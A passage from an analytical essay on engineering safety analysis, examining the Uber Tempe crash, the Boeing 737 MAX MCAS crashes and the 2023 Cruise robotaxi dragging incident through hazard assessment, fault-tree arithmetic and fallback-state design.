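| Removal of the second operator | Its own decision | Only if someone repeated the analysis after the change |
| No safety division or safety plan | Its own organisation | Doubtful, since a safety team would normally do the analysis |

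These verdicts are judgements, and someone with less confidence in STPA would rate a few of them lower. The entry on jaywalkers is the hardest to attribute to hindsight. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, including jaywalkers. The people who ran the training therefore expected this hazard, but the car's software made no provision for it. Anyone who compared the training with the software would have found the gap before the crash.

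No analysis would have predicted the exact sequence of labels, or a woman with a bicycle on that stretch of road, but that much detail wasn't necessary. The scenario "the label changes, and the system loses track of where the person is going" covers the Tempe crash and many crashes that never happened.

A serious analysis would also have listed many other scenarios, and we pick out the relevant few with hindsight. Uber's engineers might have read the entry on suppressed braking, agreed with it, and kept the suppression anyway because false alarms worried them more. The company later reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened at 45 mph. The analysis can show that suppressing braking makes one hazard less likely and another more likely. Someone with authority still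 has to decide between them, and Uber had not properly assigned that decision to anyone.

Specialist methods also have gaps. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) modelled the crash with a bow-tie, a diagram that puts an unwanted event in the middle, barriers that should prevent it on the left, and barriers that should limit the harm on the right. They chose the bow-tie because it can record who is responsible for each barrier. Their diagram included the classifier, the path prediction, the emergency braking and the operator. It left out the regulators and the pressure from company directors to deliver, both of which other investigations had identified. Analysts also wouldn't normally draw a barrier that nobody has built, such as government oversight of testing, which Arizona barely had. STPA can include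 managers and regulators as controllers, but only if the analyst thinks to put them in the control structure.

Settling the hindsight question properly would require giving analysts the design without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas report that only STPA found the cause in some comparisons of this kind, though they developed the method. No such test exists for Tempe.

The case therefore counts against the general-ability argument's third step, the assumption that able people will go looking for dangerous behaviour, more than against their ability to understand it when they do. Few of the questions in the worked example need rare expertise. A good software engineer could have asked what happens to the tracking history when the label changes, and probably someone at Uber knew the answer. Uber's engineers also showed within months that they could fix the problems. The exception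 is Uber's assumption that the operator would stay alert through dozens of uneventful laps and react within a second without a warning. Some knowledge of human factors research would have helped its engineers judge this assumption in a way that skill with software did not.

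## The Boeing 737 MAX: a wrong assumption about pilots

Unlike Uber's test group, which had no safety division when its car killed Elaine Herzberg, Boeing had decades of safety practice, a federal regulator checking its work, and engineers who knew the standard methods. Two of its 737 MAX airliners still crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, one faulty sensor caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment.

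### The accident flights

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings, and these tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS activated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, once the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

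On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds, pushing the nose down. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

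A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The captain reported several alerts after landing but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew never learned that using them had saved the flight.

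On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. By then the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued a directive about the cutout switches, and the crew discussed and apparently used them. But MCAS had already left the aircraft badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. With the stabiliser motor off, they could re-trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, notes that the wheel gets harder to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. About half a minute before impact, the crew seems to have switched the motor back on. MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and all 157 people on board died.

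### How a functional hazard assessment works

Aircraft makers begin a safety assessment with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what each system is supposed to do and ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked wrongly or operated when it shouldn't. They assign a severity class based on the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The class determines how unlikely the failure has to be and influences how much redundancy and crew training the design needs. Engineers then use FMEAs and fault trees to show that the design meets the probability target.

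| Severity class | Typical effect | Usual target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000, often with no calculation required |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious injury or death for a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

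A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. The target is that strict partly because it applies to each catastrophic condition separately. If an aircraft had 100 such conditions and each just met the target, together they would cause about one disaster every 10 million hours. No test programme could demonstrate a rate of one per billion hours, so the evidence has to come largely from analysis.

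The analysis in turn depends on the severity class, which engineers judge rather than calculate. If they rate a catastrophic condition as major, the target becomes 10,000 times less strict. They also lose a protection, because the FAA's guidance that no single component failure should be able to cause a catastrophe has no equivalent for major conditions.

### Why Boeing rated the failure as major

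Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it shouldn't, including if it moved the stabiliser all the way to the system's limit, and rated this hazard as "major" in normal flight. According to the NTSB, Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and could return to level flight with the column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches and then trimming the aircraft by hand.

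Boeing checked this in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and observing how pilots responded. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the column didn't shake and the speed and altitude alerts stayed off. The pilots in the simulator had one fairly clear problem, while the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had several at once, and some of the warnings drew their attention away from the stabiliser. Even the Lion Air crew that survived worked through three checklists, two of which concerned airspeed and altitude.

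This difficulty was already known in aviation. After an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators concluded that a series of failure messages had kept the crew from quickly diagnosing blocked speed probes. They published that finding in 2012, while Boeing was developing the MAX.

For some manoeuvres outside the normal range of flight, Boeing gave the MCAS failure the stricter class of hazardous, with a target of 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had counted the rarity of those flight conditions towards the target:

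1/1,000 (the aircraft is in that range) × 1/10,000 (the system fails) = 1/10,000,000

By this calculation, the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The multiplication is correct, but the panel observed that the approach was not standard in the industry and that the figure of 1 in 1,000 Boeing used came from guidance for choosing flight tests.

### The four-second pilot

Under FAA guidance, test pilots waited before responding to a simulated malfunction, often allowing one second to recognise it and three more to react. The delay makes sense in a test because a test pilot knows what is about to go wrong. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seemed to have turned this delay into a design assumption that any airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds.

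The panel found no studies that supported the figures. It traced the three-second reaction time back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Automation has since become more reliable, which makes crews less likely to watch it that closely, as happened with the operator in Tempe. In FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer than the times in the guidance, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers could assume a recognition time of one second without justifying it, because only shorter times needed justification.

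In a Boeing simulator in November 2012, one test pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and found the outcome catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. An engineer asked colleagues whether to raise the rating from hazardous to catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough", but the rating stayed at hazardous. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing repeated the test result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

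The committee slightly overstates the significance of this test by presenting it as close to a prediction of the crashes. The pilots were flying a wind-up turn, a progressively tighter turn that passengers would hardly ever experience, rather than a normal climb, and the runaway continued until they stopped it. Still, if a test pilot in a simulator can take 10 seconds, four seconds is a poor assumption for an airline crew on a routine flight.

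### A larger movement and an old analysis

In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. The effect of a slow response under each limit follows from that rate:

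| Time before the pilot stops the movement | Movement with the 0.6-degree limit | Movement with the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

With the original limit, MCAS stopped after about two seconds, so the stabiliser moved about as far whether the pilot took four seconds or 10 to respond. With the new limit, it kept moving for about nine seconds, which roughly matches the first movements recorded on the two accident flights. The redesign therefore made the aircraft much more dependent on the four-second assumption. One degree of movement also has more effect at high speed than at low speed, which may be why Boeing considered the high-speed case critical and thought its earlier analysis covered the change.

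Two accounts seem to disagree about whether Boeing redid the assessment. The NTSB records that pilots evaluated the revised MCAS in a motion simulator and that Boeing kept the same severity class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the written system safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Both accounts can be true if pilots tried the new version but nobody updated the written analysis.

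Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would bring the aircraft fully back into trim each time. In simulator tests, Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

Pilots weren't supposed to know that MCAS existed. On the day that programme managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. Boeing argued that crews needed the procedures for flying the aircraft more than details of its systems. The runaway procedure does work whatever the cause, but only if the crew recognises a runaway. Indonesia's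 final report on the Lion Air crash noted that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the ordinary speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser by itself.

### One sensor

Each MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between the two. Boeing had rated the hazard as major, which did not require more redundancy. The sensors stick out of the fuselage and are easy to damage. The House report cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s of ground equipment or birds damaging these sensors on US aircraft.

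Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the column. Some engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because the tanker already had it, and this may have made matters worse for the MAX.

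Several Boeing engineers asked about the angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor. In December 2015, one asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation"? In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the AOA data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. A week later, participants in a review meeting noted that a false high reading could trigger MCAS, and decided that no redesign was necessary. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told committee staff that when he approved MCAS he didn't know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

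The shutdown that the colleague described would have been a good design. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as minor, whereas an unwanted activation could destroy the aircraft. When two sensors disagree, a computer can't tell which is right, but it could have switched MCAS off without knowing, accepting the minor failure to avoid the dangerous one.

Boeing's analysis of combined failures missed, for an understandable reason, that MCAS had made a single false angle-of-attack reading dangerous. For the angle-of-attack system, engineers had examined only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. They had already rated that case as catastrophic, so they saw no need to revise the analysis when they added MCAS. But a single false reading was far more likely than this rare double failure.

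### Fault-tree arithmetic and shared causes

A second sensor helps only to the extent that the two fail for different reasons. Suppose, hypothetically, that a function has two channels, either of which is enough to keep it working, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour. In the fault tree, an AND gate joins the two failures. If they are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

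10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is ten times better than the target for a catastrophic condition. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as ice, a shared power supply or the same software error. These common-cause failures alone contribute

0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The chance of two separate failures in the same hour is still about 10⁻¹⁰, too small to affect the total. The result is 5,000 times worse than the first calculation, and the design now misses the target for a hazardous condition too.

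The obvious improvements do less than one might hope:

| Design | All failures independent | 5% of failures disable every channel |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing once in 100,000 hours | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels, each ten times more reliable | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Three channels, each failing once in 100,000 hours | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The third channel makes no real difference if the shared cause disables it too. To reach one in a billion with the original two channels, engineers would have to reduce shared causes to fewer than about one failure in 10,000. They try to do this with physically separate wiring, separate power supplies and different types of sensors, and much of the skill is in noticing what the channels have in common.

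On the MAX, the crew was the backup for the sensor. A fault tree for "the aircraft dives out of control" would have an AND gate over "the sensor reads too high" and "the crew does not stop MCAS in time". Suppose the sensor fails this way once in 100,000 hours and the crew fails to respond once in 10,000 such events. The combined rate is then 10⁻⁹ per hour, exactly the target for catastrophic failures. But the sensor failure is a common cause. It starts the dive, and it also shakes the control column and sets off the speed and altitude alerts, which makes it harder for the crew to respond. If the crew fails once in 10 events instead, the combined rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times higher.

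Boeing's assessment did not include this calculation. Boeing had already assumed, when it chose the severity class, that pilots were nearly certain to respond in time. A better estimate would have been hard to find. The NTSB notes that a joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that no methods existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

### The MAX and aviation's safety record

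Commercial aviation is still very safe overall. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote in 2019 that fatal airliner crashes worldwide had averaged one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that one passenger had died on US airlines in more than 10 years.

The MAX's fatal crash rate was far above the worldwide average. It had two fatal crashes in the 22 months between its first passenger flight in May 2017 and its worldwide grounding in March 2019. At the average rate, two fatal crashes would be expected in 5 or 6 million flights. Even 5 million flights in 22 months would have required about 7,500 a day from the start, which was impossible while airlines were still receiving the planes from the factory. Two crashes are a small sample, but they shared a cause, so chance is a weak explanation.

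Aviation's good safety record supports its approach as a whole, including maintenance, pilot training and accident investigation, but it doesn't show how much functional hazard assessment contributed. The record also comes mostly from designs that engineers had refined over many years. A new function that takes its inputs from old equipment is a harder test of the process, and a low average accident rate is weak evidence of how well the process handles one.

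### Did the process fail, or did people not follow it?

There is good evidence that the process itself was defective. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, and the company used them for all its models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for certifying a new version of an existing aircraft. That rule focused on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, so under the rule nobody had to ask how they might affect MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed the certification of MCAS in a draft that the agency never finished. They found gaps in what Boeing had told them but no "noncompliances".

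There is also good evidence that people did not follow the process. Boeing's instructions required designers to try to eliminate a hazard, or to add protective features and warnings, before they relied on the pilot. With MCAS, the designers relied on the pilot first. A federal regulation required the analysis to consider the crew's warning cues, but Boeing left most of them out. It did not check MCAS against the rule on equipment that crews use, and it designed no human factors tests for MCAS. It also did not keep its safety assessment up to date as the software changed.

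The single sensor shows how closely the two explanations are connected. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) states that reliance on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement, which seems hard to reconcile with the FAA draft. Much of the disagreement comes from how severely an unwanted MCAS activation is classified. If it is classified as catastrophic, a design in which one sensor can cause it breaks the rule against single failures, but the design can comply if the classification is only major. An error in classifying severity, the first step of the process, could therefore make a dangerous aircraft look compliant in every later step.

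On balance, the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was mainly a fault of the certification process, because Boeing took it from official guidance that nobody had tested. The failure to redo the analysis after March 2016 was mainly Boeing's fault. These two faults made each other worse. The assumption was less dangerous when MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and a fresh analysis of the larger movement would have given someone a reason to question it.

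Hindsight affects this evidence too. Democratic staff wrote the House report after receiving some 600,000 pages of records, and in that many pages one can probably find an engineer worried about almost anything. The emails about the sensor are still impressive because they describe the fault that later caused the crashes. Boeing seems to have lacked anyone with the independence and authority to insist on a checked answer. The same teams designed the systems and assessed their safety, and the international panel could not identify an independent safety group. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did that work.

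The main difficulty for the general-ability argument is its fourth step, which assumes that able people will correctly judge how severe and how likely a danger is. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft, and some of them looked for the right dangers. They misjudged the severity because they relied on an unsupported four-second figure for pilot response, even though better research on human response existed. But Boeing already had a specialised safety process, and it didn't prevent the crashes, so the case doesn't show that such a process is enough. Human factors specialists would probably have challenged the four-second figure, but the FAA had very few of them in its certification organisation.

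### What changed in certification

The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft. Boeing's new software compares both sensors, switches MCAS off if they disagree, and allows only one activation per event. Pilots now learn about MCAS and practise handling its failure in a simulator. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020.

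The NTSB had made seven recommendations for wider changes. These included reviewing every US-certified airliner type whose maker had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and developing validated methods for testing such assumptions. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and calls for safety assessments to use realistic pilot response times.

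The FAA took longer to update its rule on system safety. An advisory group recommended an update in 2001, and the FAA issued one in August 2024. The regulation itself now sets out the major, hazardous and catastrophic classes and requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. In a separate rule that year, the FAA extended its requirement for a safety management system to the large aircraft manufacturers.

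As of 2026, the new system safety rule governs new applications, while aircraft certified earlier generally keep their original rules. The new rule makes the arithmetic and the ban on single failures clearer than they were for the MAX. But engineers still have to choose the severity class, and for a new cockpit function, the right class depends on how long an unprepared crew would take to respond. Manufacturers can measure that time only by testing ordinary airline pilots with all the alerts switched on.

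## The Cruise crash of 2023: a fallback manoeuvre that did harm

Boeing added MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle better near a stall, but MCAS itself became a hazard. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over to get out of the traffic, which Cruise had designed it to do as a safety measure, and dragged her about 20 feet along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

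Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators, the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the timeline from the two reports and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light. What the reports concede against Cruise is therefore more credible than what they say in its defence.

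### From the green light to the final stop

At 9:29 p.m. the unoccupied robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards an empty crosswalk on the far side of the junction. Just over a second later, a woman stepped into it against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software correctly predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The woman then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

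| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet in front of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, now at 19.1 mph, commands braking and steering |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
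| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with its left rear tyre on her legs |

As in Tempe, the investigators found no hardware or software fault. The software had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other.

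Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely by braking 0.78 seconds before impact. Yet its conclusions state that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, two seconds earlier. The published figures don't support that. The robotaxi covered about 23 metres in those last 2.9 seconds. After hitting her it slowed at an average of 0.44 g, and at that rate it needed

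v² ÷ 2a = 7.9² ÷ (2 × 4.3) ≈ 7 metres

to stop from 17.6 mph. Even with a full second's delay, it would have stopped about 8 metres short. Exponent is on firmer ground when it says that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

### Why the car set off again

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on its estimate of the collision's severity. The car should have made an emergency stop and stayed in place after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but after a less severe side impact it looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane.

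To work out where the car had been hit, the system relied on its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the lidar detected only her raised leg, which extended towards the next lane, so the system placed her at the side of the car. The car was already in the outermost lane and still had no need to move, but the system's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it searched for a better place to stop.

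According to Exponent, either a correct impact location or a correct map would probably have kept the car still. A fault tree would show the two errors under an AND gate, which would make the failure look less likely than it was. The map error was presumably there every time a Cruise car used that stretch of road, so the car only had to get the impact location wrong as well. A pull-over of this kind also starts only after a crash, when a person is most likely to be too close for the sensors to see. The crash therefore acts as a common-cause failure, because it both triggers the manoeuvre and degrades the information the manoeuvre depends on.

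The side-impact rule was questionable even for cases where a car really had hit someone with its side, because that person can end up lying in front of the rear wheels. For collision responses, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. It had therefore registered contact with a possible person, but its rules still allowed it to drive up to 100 feet to find a stopping place.

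### Safe states and the minimal risk condition

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. A factory press is usually in a safe state when it is switched off. An airliner in flight has no safe state within reach, which is largely why aircraft need so much redundancy. Cars fall in between, because they can stop almost anywhere, but how safe they are once stopped depends on where they are and who is nearby.

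The car industry calls its fallback state the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this definition doesn't require the risk to be the lowest available.

Cruise had a graded set of responses to faults in the car:

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
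|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Carries on until the end of the day |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | Fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

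This is a sensible scheme for faults. It ranks situations by how well the car can still drive and chooses the best stopping place it can reach. But a car that has just run somebody over may be in perfect working order, as this one was, so its ability to drive doesn't indicate whether it should keep moving.

### When to pull over and when to stay still

Let p be the probability that somebody is under or against the car, and q the probability that another vehicle hits it if it waits in its lane for help. Pulling over is safer only if

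p × harm done by moving < q × harm done by being hit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two harms are equal. On a fast road, after a sensor fault and no contact with anything, p might be one in a million and q one in 1,000, so pulling over is far safer. On a 25 mph city street, after contact with a possible pedestrian, p might be one in five and q one in 10,000 if the car waits for a minute, so staying still is 2,000 times safer. The gap is so wide that the estimates could be badly wrong without changing which action is safer.

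A car that waits can also still pull over a minute later, whereas nobody can undo the harm of dragging a person. In this crash the wait could have been short, because Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, though it was already pulling over by then.

| Situation | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|
| Sensor fault on a fast road, no contact | Pull over |
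| Light bump with another car, nobody on foot nearby | Pull over once a person has checked the cameras |
| Contact with a possible pedestrian or cyclist on a slow street | Stay still and call for help |
| The same contact, with the car stopped on a railway line | Neither option is safe, and a person has to decide quickly |

Staying still can also do harm. The woman was under the car when it first stopped, so she would have needed rescuers even if it had not moved again. A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

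Cruise may have favoured pulling over because of public pressure. City emergency responders had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or got in the way at incidents. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) raises this as a possible motive, but the unredacted parts of Exponent's report give no reason beyond getting the car away from active traffic. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can lead to a death, so the preference was reasonable after an ordinary fault, but it was a poor reason to move the car after it had hit somebody.

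### The order of preference

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard by changing the design. If that isn't possible, they add protective devices, and they rely on warnings and procedures last. They use this order because each later step needs more things to go right. A protective device has to detect the danger and act in time, while a procedure needs a person who notices the danger, remembers what to do and has time to do it. Boeing's MCAS team reversed the order by relying on the pilot first.

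The hazard here is that the car moves while somebody is under it. The closest option to removing this hazard is a rule that the car never moves by itself after contact with a possible person. The rule depends on detecting the contact, which the car did in this crash. A protective device might be a sensor under the car, or software that can recognise a trapped person in a camera image. Koopman notes that the woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never classified them. The procedural option is a remote assistant who orders the car to stop, but in this crash the dragging began before the assistant could have done so.

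Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote approval before it moves after a collision like this, and that companies keep a safety driver on board while the technology is immature. A safety driver is a procedural measure, and the operator in Tempe showed how weak such measures can be. But a safety driver in the Cruise car would have had a much easier task than watching for a rare hazard over dozens of uneventful laps. Exponent concedes that an alert driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

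Cruise fixed the problem in software, and according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the updated car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The company did not explain in the recall whether it had changed the rule about side impacts or only improved how the car locates an impact. A better location estimate would help, but the car could still drive off with somebody underneath whenever the estimate was wrong.

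### Analysing the mitigation itself

Like Uber's suppression of braking, Cruise's pull-over reduced one risk and created another. Cruise also had trouble with braking. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* from a later recall, unexpected braking can increase the risk of a closely following vehicle hitting the car.

So a mitigation needs a hazard analysis of its own, like any other new function. STPA would do this by examining the command to pull over, but even a plain list of what has to be true for the manoeuvre to be safe goes a long way:

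| What has to be true | How the car judged it | On 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is under or against the car | From the estimated location of the impact | False |
| The car isn't already in a suitable place | From its map | False |
| The car can still steer and brake | From its fault monitoring | True |
| The new position is safer than the present one | Apparently by assumption | False |

The analyst then asks how a crash could make each of these judgements wrong. People fall, sensors fail to detect objects that are very close, and a damaged car may misjudge its own condition. The analyst can identify these problems without foreseeing that a hit-and-run driver would be involved.

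### A monitor that can overrule the driver

The software that drives a robotaxi is too complex for anyone to check every case. One common answer is to add a much simpler second system, called a monitor, which checks what the main controller does against a few fixed rules and can overrule it and put the car into a safe state. Engineers can test these rules far more thoroughly than the whole driving system. The monitor should have its own sensors, power and code, because otherwise a fault that affects the controller can affect the monitor too.

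A suitable rule for this hazard would be for the car to hold its brakes after contact with anything that isn't a vehicle, until a person releases them. The rule needs no map and no estimate of where the impact was. The drawback is false alarms, because a robotaxi that clips a traffic cone would block its lane until somebody looked. For pedestrians alone, the rule would rarely have applied. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reviewed 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians among them, three of which caused injuries, but gives no figure for cones.

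Cruise's collision detection used the main system's object tracking to locate the impact, so it was not independent in this sense. The dragging ended because a cruder check detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The car had no indication that a person was the cause, but it treated the difference as a malfunction and stopped. Without that check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. But the check took two seconds to trigger after the first wheel slip, and the car took three more to stop. A monitor built for this hazard would have kept the car from setting off.

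### Was it too unusual to foresee?

Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, called it an "edge case". They were right that the exact chain of events was improbable. It required a driver who didn't brake, a leg at an awkward angle and a mislabelled map, a combination no analyst would have listed in advance.

The hazard itself is much more ordinary. Somebody can end up under a car because a cyclist falls sideways or a pedestrian slides off the bonnet. Cruise's cars were programmed to stay still after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, presumably because the designers saw the danger of moving. But they seem to have missed that the car could mistake a frontal collision for a side impact.

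A rare defect also matters more in a fleet than in a single driver, because a fleet covers far more miles. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. If the 950 recalled cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 35 million miles a year and have one such collision every three and a half months to three years. All US road traffic causes a little over one death per 100 million miles. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Cruise's covers collisions that risk serious injury rather than deaths, and robotaxis might prevent other crashes that outweigh these, but Cruise's rate is for a single defect in one subsystem.

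Cruise reached its estimate in about three weeks by reviewing old driving data and running simulations. It could have done that work before the crash if somebody had asked the question, though knowing what to simulate was easier afterwards.

It is unknown whether anyone did ask. Koopman points out that Cruise may have listed the risk and accepted it, or never listed it at all, and both investigations left the company's safety processes out of their scope. If Cruise never listed the risk, the general-ability argument fails here at its third step, that able people will look for the danger. If Cruise listed the risk and accepted it, the company misjudged it. A shortage of engineering talent is the least likely explanation, because Cruise had a fix running in its supervised test cars within about a month.

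### What Cruise told the regulators

After an incident, a company has to find out what happened, stop it from happening again and tell the people who need to know. Cruise was slow to find out. Its remote staff had watched the car pull over, and a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. Yet the company first graded the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the top grade. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in the crisis channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

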